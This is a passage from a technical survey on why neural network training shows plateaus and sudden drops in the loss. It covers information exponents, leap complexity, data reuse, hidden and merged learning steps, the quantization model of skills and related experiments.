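where x is a vector of d independent Gaussian inputs, v is an unknown direction of length 1, and f is a known function. This is a single-index model. The learner uses online SGD, in which every step uses a new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

The answer depends on how f breaks down into Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z

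For a Gaussian z, the Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and a sum of them can represent any reasonable f. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero whose polynomial has a nonzero coefficient in that sum. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it equals He₃(z) + 3He₁(z). Subtracting 3z removes the linear part and raises the exponent to 3.

Let m be the overlap between the learner's weight vector and v. Ben Arous and colleagues show that the average loss is a constant minus a sum of terms in m, m², m³ and so on, each proportional to the matching squared Hermite coefficient. Near m = 0, the loss falls only as mᵏ, the lowest power with a nonzero coefficient. For He₃ and an overlap of 0.03, the loss is about 0.003 percent below its value at zero overlap. If k is 2 or more, the gradient vanishes at zero overlap, so a random start is close to a critical point. For k = 3, that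 point is a non-strict saddle because the loss falls on one side and rises on the other.

### Why the search takes a power of the dimension

The number of examples follows from two estimates, the first of which ignores noise. The overlap m starts at 1/√d, and with learning rate δ, each step increases it by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹, up to a constant factor.

- For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant speed and becomes large after about d/δ steps.
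- For k = 2, it grows exponentially, which takes about (d/δ) ln d steps.
- For k = 3, it grows as dm/dt = m², which takes about d^(3/2)/δ steps.

The cases k = 2 and k = 3 match two- and three-layer linear networks, with the initial overlap in place of the initial weight.

The second estimate limits the learning rate. Each example also pushes the overlap in a random direction by about δ/d, and over T steps these pushes add up to about δ√T/d. This total must not exceed the initial overlap of 1/√d, so δ√T can be at most about √d. For k = 3, the first estimate gives δ = d^(3/2)/T, and substituting this into the limit gives T ≥ d². For larger exponents k, the same argument gives T ≥ dᵏ⁻¹.

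With 1,000 inputs, and without constants or additional logarithmic factors, the comparison is:

| Information exponent | Example of f | Initial pull, mᵏ⁻¹ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 1 | d = 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | 0.03 | d ln d ≈ 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.001 | d² = 1,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these amounts are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that online SGD fails with far fewer samples. Their version of SGD resets the weight vector to length 1 after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves roughly the same lower bound for standard SGD, which has no such reset.

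Once the overlap is large, progress is much faster. Ben Arous and colleagues estimate that the rest of the descent takes about d examples, whatever the exponent. Their simplified equation agrees with this at an ordinary learning rate, but at the reduced rate that the search requires for k = 3, it gives about d^(3/2), or 32,000 examples. That is still only 3 percent of the million used in the search, so the loss drops in a discrete step.

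The timing of the search phase is hard to predict. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, runs with z³ − 3z followed visibly different paths through this phase, while runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 stayed close together.

Inspecting the weights during the plateau would not give much warning either. Without noise, the overlap for k = 3 only doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06, in the first half of the plateau, and it reaches 0.3 after 90 percent of the plateau has passed. In linear networks with well-separated modes, by contrast, silent alignment can settle the directions of the weights long before the loss drops.

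The same mechanism operates without labels. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) analyzes a single neuron that searches for sparse hidden features in its inputs. The learning time grows roughly as d² if the features' distributions are skewed and as d³ if they are symmetric, which corresponds to exponents of 3 and 4. Simulations of the skewed case matched the predicted growth. More hidden features shorten the search only logarithmically.

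### The leap of a target

The information exponent describes only the first search. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced a measure for targets whose parts a network can learn in sequence. Take d inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two targets that depend on only three of them:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

x₁x₂x₃

A target's leap depends on how many new variables each term introduces when the terms are added one at a time. Each order of the terms has a largest such number, and the leap is the smallest value of that number over all orders. In the first target, every term adds one variable, so the leap is 1. Such functions are called staircase functions. The second target introduces three variables at once, so its leap is 3. With Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a new variable that appears as He₃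 counts three times. The leap of a single-index target is therefore its information exponent.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to learn almost any target that depends on a fixed number of variables. For d = 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 steps for the staircase and 1,000,000 for x₁x₂x₃ alone.

The difference comes from the size of the gradients that the terms produce. At the start, a neuron's weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are each about 0.03. The term x₁x₂x₃ produces a gradient on w₁ proportional to w₂w₃, which is about 0.001, and its gradients on the other two weights are equally small. In the staircase, the term x₁ produces a gradient of about 1 on w₁. Once w₁ has grown, the gradient on w₂ from x₁x₂ rises from about 0.03 to about 1. Once w₂ has grown too, the gradient on w₃ from x₁x₂x₃ is just as large, because w₁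 and w₂ are no longer small.

Adding a term can therefore make a target much faster to learn. With d = 1,000 inputs, the conjectured number of steps for x₁x₂x₃x₄ is d³, or a billion. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, it is about d, or a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kernel methods don't benefit from the added term because their features are fixed. Abbe and colleagues show that these methods need on the order of d⁴ examples or features for both targets.

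### What the proof covers

Abbe and colleagues prove their upper bound for a narrower class of targets and a modified form of training. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on individual input coordinates rather than on arbitrary directions. Its terms are nested, so each contains all the factors of the previous one, and each introduces a leap of at least 2. The network has two layers and a smooth activation.

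Training updates the first layer alone, then the second layer alone, while the biases stay fixed. After each first-layer step, a projection rescales the small weights to a combined length of 1 and caps the large ones. Under these conditions, suitable neurons find all the relevant inputs in about d^(D−1) steps, where D is the largest leap. The proof that the second layer then fits the target covers targets with several terms only if they are sums of plain products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

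This proof covers x₁x₂x₃ on its own, with Gaussian inputs, but not the staircase, because the staircase's leaps are too small. Abbe and colleagues had shown in 2022 that very wide two-layer networks can learn staircases with ±1 inputs in about d steps.

The proof gives less information about the individual plateaus than about the total time. For a target with a leap of 2 followed by a leap of 3, training at a constant learning rate finds the first group of variables after about d^1.5 steps and the second after about d². With d = 1,000 inputs, that is about 32,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Adjusting the learning rate between leaps reduces the first time to about d steps. Abbe and colleagues prove the sequence of saddles only when the leaps increase in size, and leave other orders open.

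### When the staircase disappears

Training on a staircase function does not usually produce a staircase-shaped loss curve. When Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 inputs, the network learned all three variables in fewer than 5,000 steps, without visible saddles. Learning each variable makes the next easier to learn, but the delays between them are too short to produce separate drops in the loss.

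Plateaus appeared when the leaps were larger. In another of the 2023 experiments, five-layer networks learned x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, whose leaps are 1, 2 and 3. The plateaus became more distinct as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400. A network can therefore learn a hierarchy of features either smoothly or in steps, depending on the sizes of the leaps.

Symmetry can cause a plateau even when the leap is 1. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ treats its three variables identically, so the first-layer weights initially turn toward all three equally. They must break this symmetry before the network can fit the product, much as Saad and Solla's units had to become different from one another. Because of such exact symmetries, the conjecture covers "almost any" target rather than every target.

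### Plateaus that belong to the algorithm

Online SGD with small steps uses the labels mainly through averages of the label y times some function of the inputs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) cites a lower bound for algorithms limited to such averages. When the information exponent is 3, these algorithms need about d^1.5 examples, where d is the number of inputs, or about 32,000 examples when d is 1,000. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note in *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) that a version of online SGD with a smoothed loss achieves this bound.

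Reusing examples can shorten the search further. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a network on He₃ with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the weights clearly overlapped with the correct direction. When every step used a new batch, the network learned nothing over the same period, although it saw more data.

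The first step on a batch shifts the network's response to each example by an amount that depends on that example's label. In the second step, this shift combines with the label again, so powers such as y² and y³ enter the gradient. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero but the average of y³z is 324, so the second step can detect a linear signal that was absent from the first.

Dandi and colleagues prove that two steps are enough for a broad class of targets, including some with large leaps. This refutes a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to about d^(Leap/2). Targets that are even functions, such as He₄, remain hard to learn in a fixed number of steps because v and −v produce the same labels.

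The generative exponent extends the information exponent to methods that can transform the labels. It is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Tsiolis and colleagues give the resulting growth rates for SGD, which for He₃ and 1,000 inputs amount to the following, again without constants or logarithms:

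| Training method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Online SGD | d² = 1,000,000 |
| Online SGD with a smoothed loss | d^1.5 ≈ 32,000 |
| SGD that uses each example twice, with suitable learning rates | d = 1,000 |

Reusing each example shortens the search only if the learning rate is large enough. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that if the first of the two steps on each example is too small, the powers of the label have too little effect and the search remains long. They also obtain a short search without a second pass, by updating the output layer with a large learning rate just before the first layer. The output weight then already depends on the label, and the first layer's gradient multiplies that weight by the label again.

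This result raises a problem for theories based on gradient flow, the limit of small learning rates. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on a fixed data set to benefit from reuse as well. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known guarantees for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though it uses every example at every moment. For quadratic targets, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that discrete full-batch training needs fewer examples than online SGD, which needs about d log d.

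Transforming the labels does not shorten every search. If the inputs are ±1, the label x₁x₂x₃ is also ±1, and any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Its square is always 1 and its cube is the original label, so the powers that reveal the direction in He₃ add no information about these three variables.

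## When many features are learned at once

The networks in most of the earlier examples had only a few features to learn. A large network may learn thousands, and its total loss usually falls smoothly. This can happen in two very different ways. The steps may be hidden because each feature is still learned in its own quick change but affects the total loss too little for the change to be visible. A narrower measurement, such as the loss on one subtask, would reveal it. Or the steps may have merged, with neighbouring features rising together, so that there is no clear count of how many the network has learned at a given time.

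### A sum of sharp steps

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that a network can learn many features in hidden steps. Their target is a sum of P features,

f(x) = a₁σ(v₁ · x) + a₂σ(v₂ · x) + ⋯ + a_P σ(v_P · x)

The input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, the directions v₁, …, v_P are perpendicular, and the strengths a₁, …, a_P are in decreasing order. The function σ is even and has an information exponent above 2, so online SGD takes a long time to find any one direction. An example is He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, whose exponent is 4. The student is a two-layer network with very small initial weights, and online SGD trains both layers together.

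For He₄ and gradient flow, let q be the squared overlap between a student neuron and a direction of strength a. While q is small, it follows

dq/dt = 8aq²

This is the same kind of growth as in linear self-attention, so the overlap rises sharply only late, around the time 1/(8a q(0)). Ren and colleagues prove that online SGD keeps this timing even when many features compete for the same neurons. A feature's squared overlap is at most 1/√d until shortly before its predicted time. Shortly after that time, it is close to 1 and the neuron has grown to the right size. As a fraction of the waiting time, both gaps go to zero as d grows. Up to a small error, the loss is therefore a staircase, and learning the feature of strength a lowers it by an amount proportional to a².

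Learning one feature barely affects the learning of the others because, as in alternating gradient flows, neurons that have not yet learned a feature are too small to affect the output, and learned features no longer contribute to the error. The network next learns the remaining feature with the largest product of strength and initial squared overlap, so the order depends partly on the random initialization.

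When the feature strengths follow a power law, a_p proportional to p^(−β) with β above 1/2, the steps in the loss merge into a smooth curve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the student learns the p-th feature at a time proportional to p^β, and the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of neurons.

### The hundredth step

The case β = 1 shows how the steps stop being visible. The numbers below are calculated directly from the simplified equation and do not come from the paper. The strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every feature starts with a squared overlap of 1/d, where d = 1,000. The p-th feature arrives at a time proportional to p. The remaining loss is then about 1/p, and the feature removes 1/p², or about 1/p of what remains. The last column gives the time between this feature's arrival and the next one's, divided by the time this feature's squared overlap takes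 to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

| Feature | Arrival time (first = 1) | Share of remaining loss removed | Gap ÷ rise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.75 |

The hundredth step lowers the loss by only about 1 percent, which would be hard to see in a noisy loss curve. The gaps between arrivals stay equal, but weaker features rise more slowly, so from about the 75th feature on, the next one arrives before the current one has finished, and training no longer pauses between them. Each feature still has its own neuron, so a plot of that neuron's overlap with the feature would show a long wait followed by a quick rise, even when the step is hidden in the total loss.

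This calculation ignores interference between neurons, the noise of SGD, the limited width of the student and the time each neuron needs to grow after it aligns with a feature. It also assumes equal initial overlaps, which random initialization does not produce. The 100th and 101st features differ in strength by only 1 percent, so a slightly larger difference in their initial squared overlaps can reverse their order.

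The theorem avoids the overlapping rises by requiring an enormous number of inputs, d. For a student to learn all of 100 features, its condition requires d to be at least 10⁴⁸, ignoring constants, though a milder condition may well be enough. The proof also requires an unusually small learning rate. At the rate used in earlier proofs for a single feature, SGD noise could shift each feature's arrival time by a constant factor, far more than the gap between the arrival times of neighbouring features.

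Simulations suggest that the smooth total does not depend on these extreme conditions. Ren and colleagues trained students of different widths on 1,024 features with 2,048 inputs and β = 0.8, using gradient descent on the average loss. The early steps blended into a smooth power law, followed by a plateau where the student had no unused neurons left. By the calculation above, the student would learn only about the first 120 of these features separately.

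The proof covers only uncorrelated inputs and features with an information exponent above 2. Ren and colleagues use the high exponent to show that the features develop almost independently, so their result does not apply to features that a network can find quickly.

### A threshold that moves through the spectrum

Martin and colleagues found a different outcome in two-layer linear networks. Their exact solution describes silent alignment in finite networks, and it can still be used when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in fixed proportion. The modes then also grow in number, and their strengths fill a continuous range.

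The assumptions about the inputs, hidden layer and initial weights are the same as for finite networks. Each column of the first layer starts with squared length 2ρ, so ρ sets the initialization scale. As ρ goes to zero, training separates into two phases.

The first phase is silent alignment. Its time scale does not depend on ρ, and the loss stays at its initial value. If the hidden layer has more units than the target has modes, the error in the learned input directions shrinks exponentially. With fewer units, the modes just above a cutoff must be separated from those just below it. Their strengths are almost equal, so the error shrinks only as 1/t.

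The learning phase takes place on the longer time scale log(1/ρ). Write the time as t = s log(1/ρ). A mode of strength x would by then have grown to about

ρe^(2xt) = ρ^(1 − 2xs)

if nothing had stopped its growth. For small ρ, this number is enormous when x is above 1/(2s) and tiny when x is below it. The network has therefore learned the modes above the threshold 1/(2s) and almost nothing of the modes below it. With ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and s = 0.3, for example, the threshold is 1.67. A mode of strength 1.8 has already levelled off at its final value, while a mode of strength 1.5 is still at about 10⁻⁴.

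As s increases, the threshold falls, and Martin and colleagues prove that the remaining loss comes entirely from the modes below it. Suppose the strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2. By calculation from their formula, the loss stays at its initial value until s = 0.25, falls to 52 percent of that value at s = 0.3 and 14 percent at s = 0.4, and reaches zero at s = 0.5. The loss has one plateau, at the start, and then declines smoothly. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the decline stops when the network reaches its maximum rank.

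Lampinen and Ganguli described a similar process in 2019, in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks*. According to Martin and colleagues, the earlier work found that learning sweeps through the singular values as a wave, but it started from weights already aligned with the data. Martin and colleagues obtain the moving threshold with weights that start in random directions, so the network has to find the modes as well as strengthen them.

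### Why the order of the limits matters

For a network of fixed size, Martin and colleagues recover the known saddle-to-saddle result from the same equations. As ρ goes to zero, the network learns each mode in a separate jump when the threshold passes that mode's strength, provided that the strengths differ. In simulations with 24 and 96 inputs, the jumps became sharper as ρ shrank. The continuous process appears when the size of the network goes to infinity before ρ goes to zero.

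The condition for separating two modes in a two-layer network explains the difference. If N strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2, neighbouring strengths near 2 differ by a fraction of only 1/(2N). Separating the closest pairs requires log(1/ρ) to exceed about 8.8N, so ρ must be below about 10⁻³⁸ for 10 modes and 10⁻³⁸² for 100. Adding modes brings the steps closer together, and reducing ρ separates them only logarithmically. A large two-layer network with any realistic initialization is therefore much closer to the continuous limit than to the staircase.

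In one of Martin and colleagues' simulations, a network with 500 inputs and 275 hidden units still followed the smooth loss curve at ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any practical initialization. If the strengths of the 275 modes it could learn had been spread evenly between 1 and 2, about 20 modes would have been between 10 and 90 percent learned at a typical moment. By the time two neighbouring modes became visible, the stronger one would have grown only about 1.25 times as much as the weaker one, so the network's own directions would still have been mixtures of the two.

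These steps have merged. Someone who already knows the target's modes can still plot the rise of each one, but the network's weights no longer divide cleanly into learned and unlearned parts, so any count of the modes learned so far depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

Merging on this scale happens partly because the network has two layers. By direct calculation, a three-layer network with aligned and balanced weights could separate 275 evenly spaced modes with initial weights of about 0.001, whereas a two-layer network would need a ρ of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. Martin and colleagues leave open how alignment and growth proceed in deeper networks that start from random directions, and whether their two phases still occur in such networks with many modes.

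The continuous result also assumes that no mode is much stronger than the rest. A target with a few unusually strong modes would still produce separate early steps in the singular values. But if the strengths of those modes stay bounded as the number of modes grows, their share of the total loss shrinks toward zero, and the steps are no longer visible in the loss.

### Skills used at different frequencies

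In a language model, many features matter only for some inputs. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that such models learn a large set of indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

- The network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
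- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness.
- The frequencies at which the quanta are useful follow a power law, with the k-th quantum useful on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

The hypothesis was meant to explain why the loss of large models falls as a smooth power law while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is useful, the loss that further learning could still remove after n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). The n-th quantum therefore removes about α/n of this remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 as model size grew in the language models they studied. The hundredth quantum would then remove less than a tenth of a percent of the remaining loss.

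They tested the idea on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains a string of 100 bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. The subtask determines which three bits matter, and the network must report whether their sum is odd or even. With bits written as ±1, this is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is hard to find in high dimension. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

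In a network with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Given the subtasks' frequencies, the most common subtask accounts for about 34 percent of the initial average loss and the hundredth most common for about 0.05 percent, but learning the hundredth still reduces the loss on that subtask from one bit to nearly zero.

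Michaud and colleagues expected the time needed to learn a subtask to be inversely proportional to its frequency, but it grew only as the inverse frequency to the power 0.81. As a result, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps, not the predicted 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quanta model usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which predicts equal exponents for training time and model size, but does not claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

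### A solvable model of the parity task

The quantization hypothesis assumes abrupt learning without deriving it from the training dynamics. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied dynamics for the parity task. In their model, the function that solves each subtask is built in, and training only has to adjust its strength, which is a product of two weights. If R is the strength of a skill, S its correct value and p the frequency of its subtask, gradient flow with learning rate η gives

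R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1)e^(−2ηpSt))

This is the logistic curve of the two-layer linear network, and the skill's frequency p helps set its speed. The skills do not interact because no input belongs to two subtasks. They all follow the same curve, stretched in time by a factor of 1/p.

A real network has to discover the three relevant bits before it can use them, so Nam and colleagues added one constant to slow the model down. They fitted this constant to a two-layer network learning a single skill, which learned about 22 times more slowly than the original model. With the constant fixed at this value, the model predicted when a network with five subtasks would learn each of them. It gave an equivalent result for a transformer. This is good evidence that the logistic curve describes the timing of separate skills, although five skills are few and the task itself keeps them separate.

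The model also predicts when the steps would be visible in the total loss. With α = 0.6, as in the five-skill experiment, and an initial strength of one millionth of the correct value, the first four skills meet the condition for separating two modes. From the fifth on, each skill starts to rise before the previous one has finished. This hides the later steps in the total loss, but each is still visible in the loss on its own subtask.

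However, a smooth power law in the total loss is not evidence for hidden steps. If each skill improved along an exponential curve with no plateau, at a speed still proportional to its frequency, direct calculation shows that the total loss would fall as t^(−α/(α+1)). Nam and colleagues derive the same exponent for logistic curves. The exponent depends on how often each skill is useful and how its learning speed varies with that frequency, but not on whether the skill is learned abruptly. Determining whether learning is abrupt requires measuring skills separately.

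### Looking for separate skills in a language model

Ordinary text doesn't come with subtask labels, so Michaud and colleagues tried to identify a language model's skills from its gradients. They assumed that if a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two words, changing its weights would affect both predictions similarly. The gradients of the loss on those two words should then point in similar directions.

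They applied this idea to the smallest model in the Pythia family, a set of openly available language models of different sizes. It has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert between text and internal representations. They chose 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicted confidently and correctly, computed the gradient for each, and sorted the tokens into groups with similar gradients. When they used 400 groups, many corresponded to a recognizable skill. In one group, for example, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, and the correct number varied. In most groups, though, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason.

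The sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law with a measured exponent of −1.24. The hypothesis predicts −1.08, based on how the models' loss falls with size. Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. In a test on the parity task, for example, the method gave about −1.1 when the true exponent was −1.4. The agreement for the language model is therefore weak evidence for the predicted frequencies.

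This grouping of tokens is even weaker evidence for discrete learning. The gradients came from a finished model, so the groups show which predictions rely on similar mechanisms but not when or how quickly the model acquired those mechanisms. The method divides the tokens into as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the model has that many separate skills. Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, partly because the method had trouble grouping them. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and they are among the best candidates for a computation that appears abruptly.

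Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They found that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This fits the hypothesis if most tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The parity task shows that hidden steps can produce a smooth total loss, but for language models the gradient evidence fits hidden steps, merged steps and gradual learning about equally well.

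## Experiments that make steps appear, vanish or hide

Repeating a training run with one thing changed can show what the steps depend on. Most such experiments record the loss, which is weak evidence for saddles. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so a flat loss means a small gradient, but the nearest critical point may be far away. Negative curvature during the plateau would be better evidence, as would weights close to those of a narrower network.

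### Self-supervised learning from small weights

Some of the clearest steps in large networks appear in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. The network turns each image into a list of d numbers, called its embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of two random crops of the same image to be similar while penalizing redundancy among the d numbers. One such loss, Barlow Twins, correlates the numbers for one crop with those for the other and penalizes differences between the resulting matrix and the identity matrix.

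Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified version with a single linear layer. From suitably aligned initial weights, training splits into independent directions. If λ is the eigenvalue of the correlation matrix along one direction, and g measures how consistently that direction appears in both crops, then

dλ/dt = 8gλ(1 − λ)

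This is the same logistic equation as in the two-layer linear network. A single layer trained on labels with squared error has no plateau. Here, though, the loss depends on correlations, which are computed from products of pairs of outputs, so it contains products of weights even without a second layer.

Each direction contributes (1 − λ)² to the loss, so learning it lowers the loss by about 1, however weak it is, whereas in labelled tasks weak directions produce small steps. Simon and colleagues tested the theory on crops of 500 photographs, using ten-dimensional embeddings and initial weights of about 10⁻⁷. The loss closely followed the predicted staircase.

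They then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on the STL-10 image collection with three losses, multiplying the initial weights by 0.093 for Barlow Twins, 0.087 for SimCLR and 0.133 for VICReg. The loss fell in steps, and the embeddings gained dimensions at each step. The eigenvalues of a hidden layer jumped at the same times, although the theory covers only the final embeddings.

These runs are not a clean test of initialization scale. Simon and colleagues tuned the multipliers to give clear steps without slowing training too much. They also lowered the learning rate, from 0.5 to 0.01 in the case of SimCLR. For Barlow Twins, they reweighted the loss and removed a normalization step as well. They did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

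In the runs with ordinary initialization and learning rates, most eigenvalues at any moment were either still in a low band or already in a high one, with few in between. Individual directions therefore still rose quickly compared with the length of the run. But with Barlow Twins and VICReg, they seemed to rise a few at a time, so the network no longer paused after each one. SimCLR kept clearer steps, visible even in its loss curve, and Simon and colleagues could not explain the difference.

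The steps were mostly visible in the eigenvalues rather than the total loss, partly because there were so many steps. The Barlow Twins embeddings had 512 dimensions, so in the simplified theory each step would remove only about 0.2 percent of the initial loss.

Saddle-to-saddle theories predict that the network computes something of low rank at each plateau, so measuring eigenvalues tests them more fully than examining the shape of the loss curve. However, Simon and colleagues did not measure whether the weights approached a critical point. Their theory also did not fully predict what the network learned. Even when given the trained network's similarity measure, it captured only a little over half of the space spanned by the real embeddings.

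### Turning up feature learning

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of feature learning more systematically in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They divided each network's output by a number γ, swept γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and subtracted the initial output so that every run started with an output of zero.

For an L-layer ReLU network without biases, dividing the output by γ is equivalent to multiplying every initial weight by γ^(−1/L) and adjusting the learning rate. With four layers and γ = 10,000, the initial weights become ten times smaller. A large γ therefore corresponds to a small initialization, and a small γ gives lazy training.

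The experiments covered fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, as well as vision transformers. Most used enlarged versions of standard image collections, so that training rarely repeated an image. With large γ, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped. At very large γ, one or more plateaus often followed. A vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet, for example, had two more plateaus after the first drop.

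In networks with three or more layers, the first plateau lasted for a number of steps proportional to γ/η, where η is the learning rate. The largest usable learning rate grows as γ^(2/L). In a four-layer network, raising γ a hundredfold therefore makes the first plateau 100 times longer at a fixed learning rate, but only 10 times longer at the largest usable one.

Atanasov and colleagues plotted the loss against ηt/γ, where t is the number of steps, and found that the early curves for different large values of γ coincided. This agrees with their theory of escape from the first saddle, but the curves would coincide even without a saddle, because the gradient is proportional to 1/γ in any landscape as long as the output is negligible.

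They also found that the network changed while the loss was flat. During the first plateau, the similarities between images in the last hidden layer became more like the similarities between their labels. This extended silent alignment from linear networks to realistic ones, though the change was subtle in a convolutional network. The result depended on how they measured the overall size of the similarity matrix. With one measure, alignment rose before the loss dropped, while with two others it sometimes dipped.

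Measuring curvature could have tested for saddles more directly. Atanasov and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and found that it rose to about 2/η as the first plateau ended. At large γ, however, numerical errors made this measurement unreliable early in training. Identifying a strict saddle also requires checking whether the smallest eigenvalue is negative, which the largest eigenvalue generally doesn't show.

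Clear steps made little difference to the final result. After escaping the plateau, networks with large γ reached about the same loss as networks with γ near 1, and their outputs on test images agreed closely with one another. Raising γ further only lengthened training, so practitioners have little reason to use the settings that make steps most visible. Noise also had little influence, since changing the batch size by orders of magnitude at a fixed learning rate left the average loss curve almost unchanged.

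Bantzis and colleagues cite both sets of experiments as motivation for their theory of deep ReLU networks. The theory covers only the first escape, so it does not explain the later plateaus.

### The inputs can hide a plateau

Plateaus were a well-known nuisance in the 1990s, but people who train modern networks seldom report them. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, suspected that the data explained part of the change. Plateaus appeared when a small network was trained on the IRIS flower measurements but not when a larger one was trained on the MNIST handwritten digits.

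Those two networks differed in size as well as data. For a fairer comparison, Yoshida and Okada trained students with two hidden units to imitate a teacher network, using flower measurements, digits or random noise as inputs. The loss curves still looked very different. The runs on random noise used a lower learning rate, but the curves for flower measurements and digits looked very different even with the same learning rate.

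To find out why, they extended Saad and Solla's equations to inputs with unequal variances and correlations. They showed that with very many inputs, the data affect these equations only through the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. They then solved the equations numerically, changing first the average of these variances and then their spread.

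Lowering the average variance made the plateau longer but put it at a lower loss, where it was harder to see. The effect on length was stronger than in a linear network, where halving every variance exactly doubles the learning time. The average variance is about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada therefore warn that MNIST runs that seem to have no plateau may be on a very long one, at a loss so low that it looks like the end of training.

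In the second test, they held the average at 1 and gave half the directions a higher variance than the other half. Widening the gap between the two variances shortened the plateau itself, instead of making it harder to see.

These measurements depend on what counts as a plateau. Yoshida and Okada defined a plateau as any period when the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final speed. This definition can detect a plateau at a very low loss that would not be visible in a plot of the loss itself.

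Their equations also track how similar the student's units are to the teacher's, so the calculations address a known cause of plateaus, which is that hidden units have not yet specialized. The runs on real data recorded only the loss. The student had only two hidden units, so the results concern a single delay, not a sequence of saddles.

Rawal and DeWeese found that the inputs can also change a plateau in another way, in deep networks with smooth activations. The time to escape the first plateau is inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of the target times the input vector. Suppose the target is a single tanh feature whose strength does not depend on the variance of its input direction. If that variance is a hundredth of the largest one, Γ is, by direct calculation, ten times smaller than for the same feature along the largest-variance direction. The first plateau then lasts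 about ten times longer, although the feature contributes just as much to the target.

### Skip connections and normalization

A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers and adds it back later. Residual networks use skip connections throughout, which made very deep networks much easier to train. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, attributed part of the improvement to the removal of three kinds of region where training is slow. In these regions, a unit drops out, two units become identical, or several units become linearly dependent. These regions closely match the invariant manifolds that Zhang and colleagues later described, on which a wide network behaves like a narrower one.

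According to the survey *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), skip connections keep units active even when their adjustable incoming weights are zero. They also give otherwise identical units different inputs, so these units stay distinct. Orhan and Pitkow offer evidence that this speeds up training, but faster training does not show whether the steps have disappeared.

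A small calculation shows that the effect depends on how many layers the connection skips. With a skip connection around each weight, a chain of three layers multiplies its input by

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)

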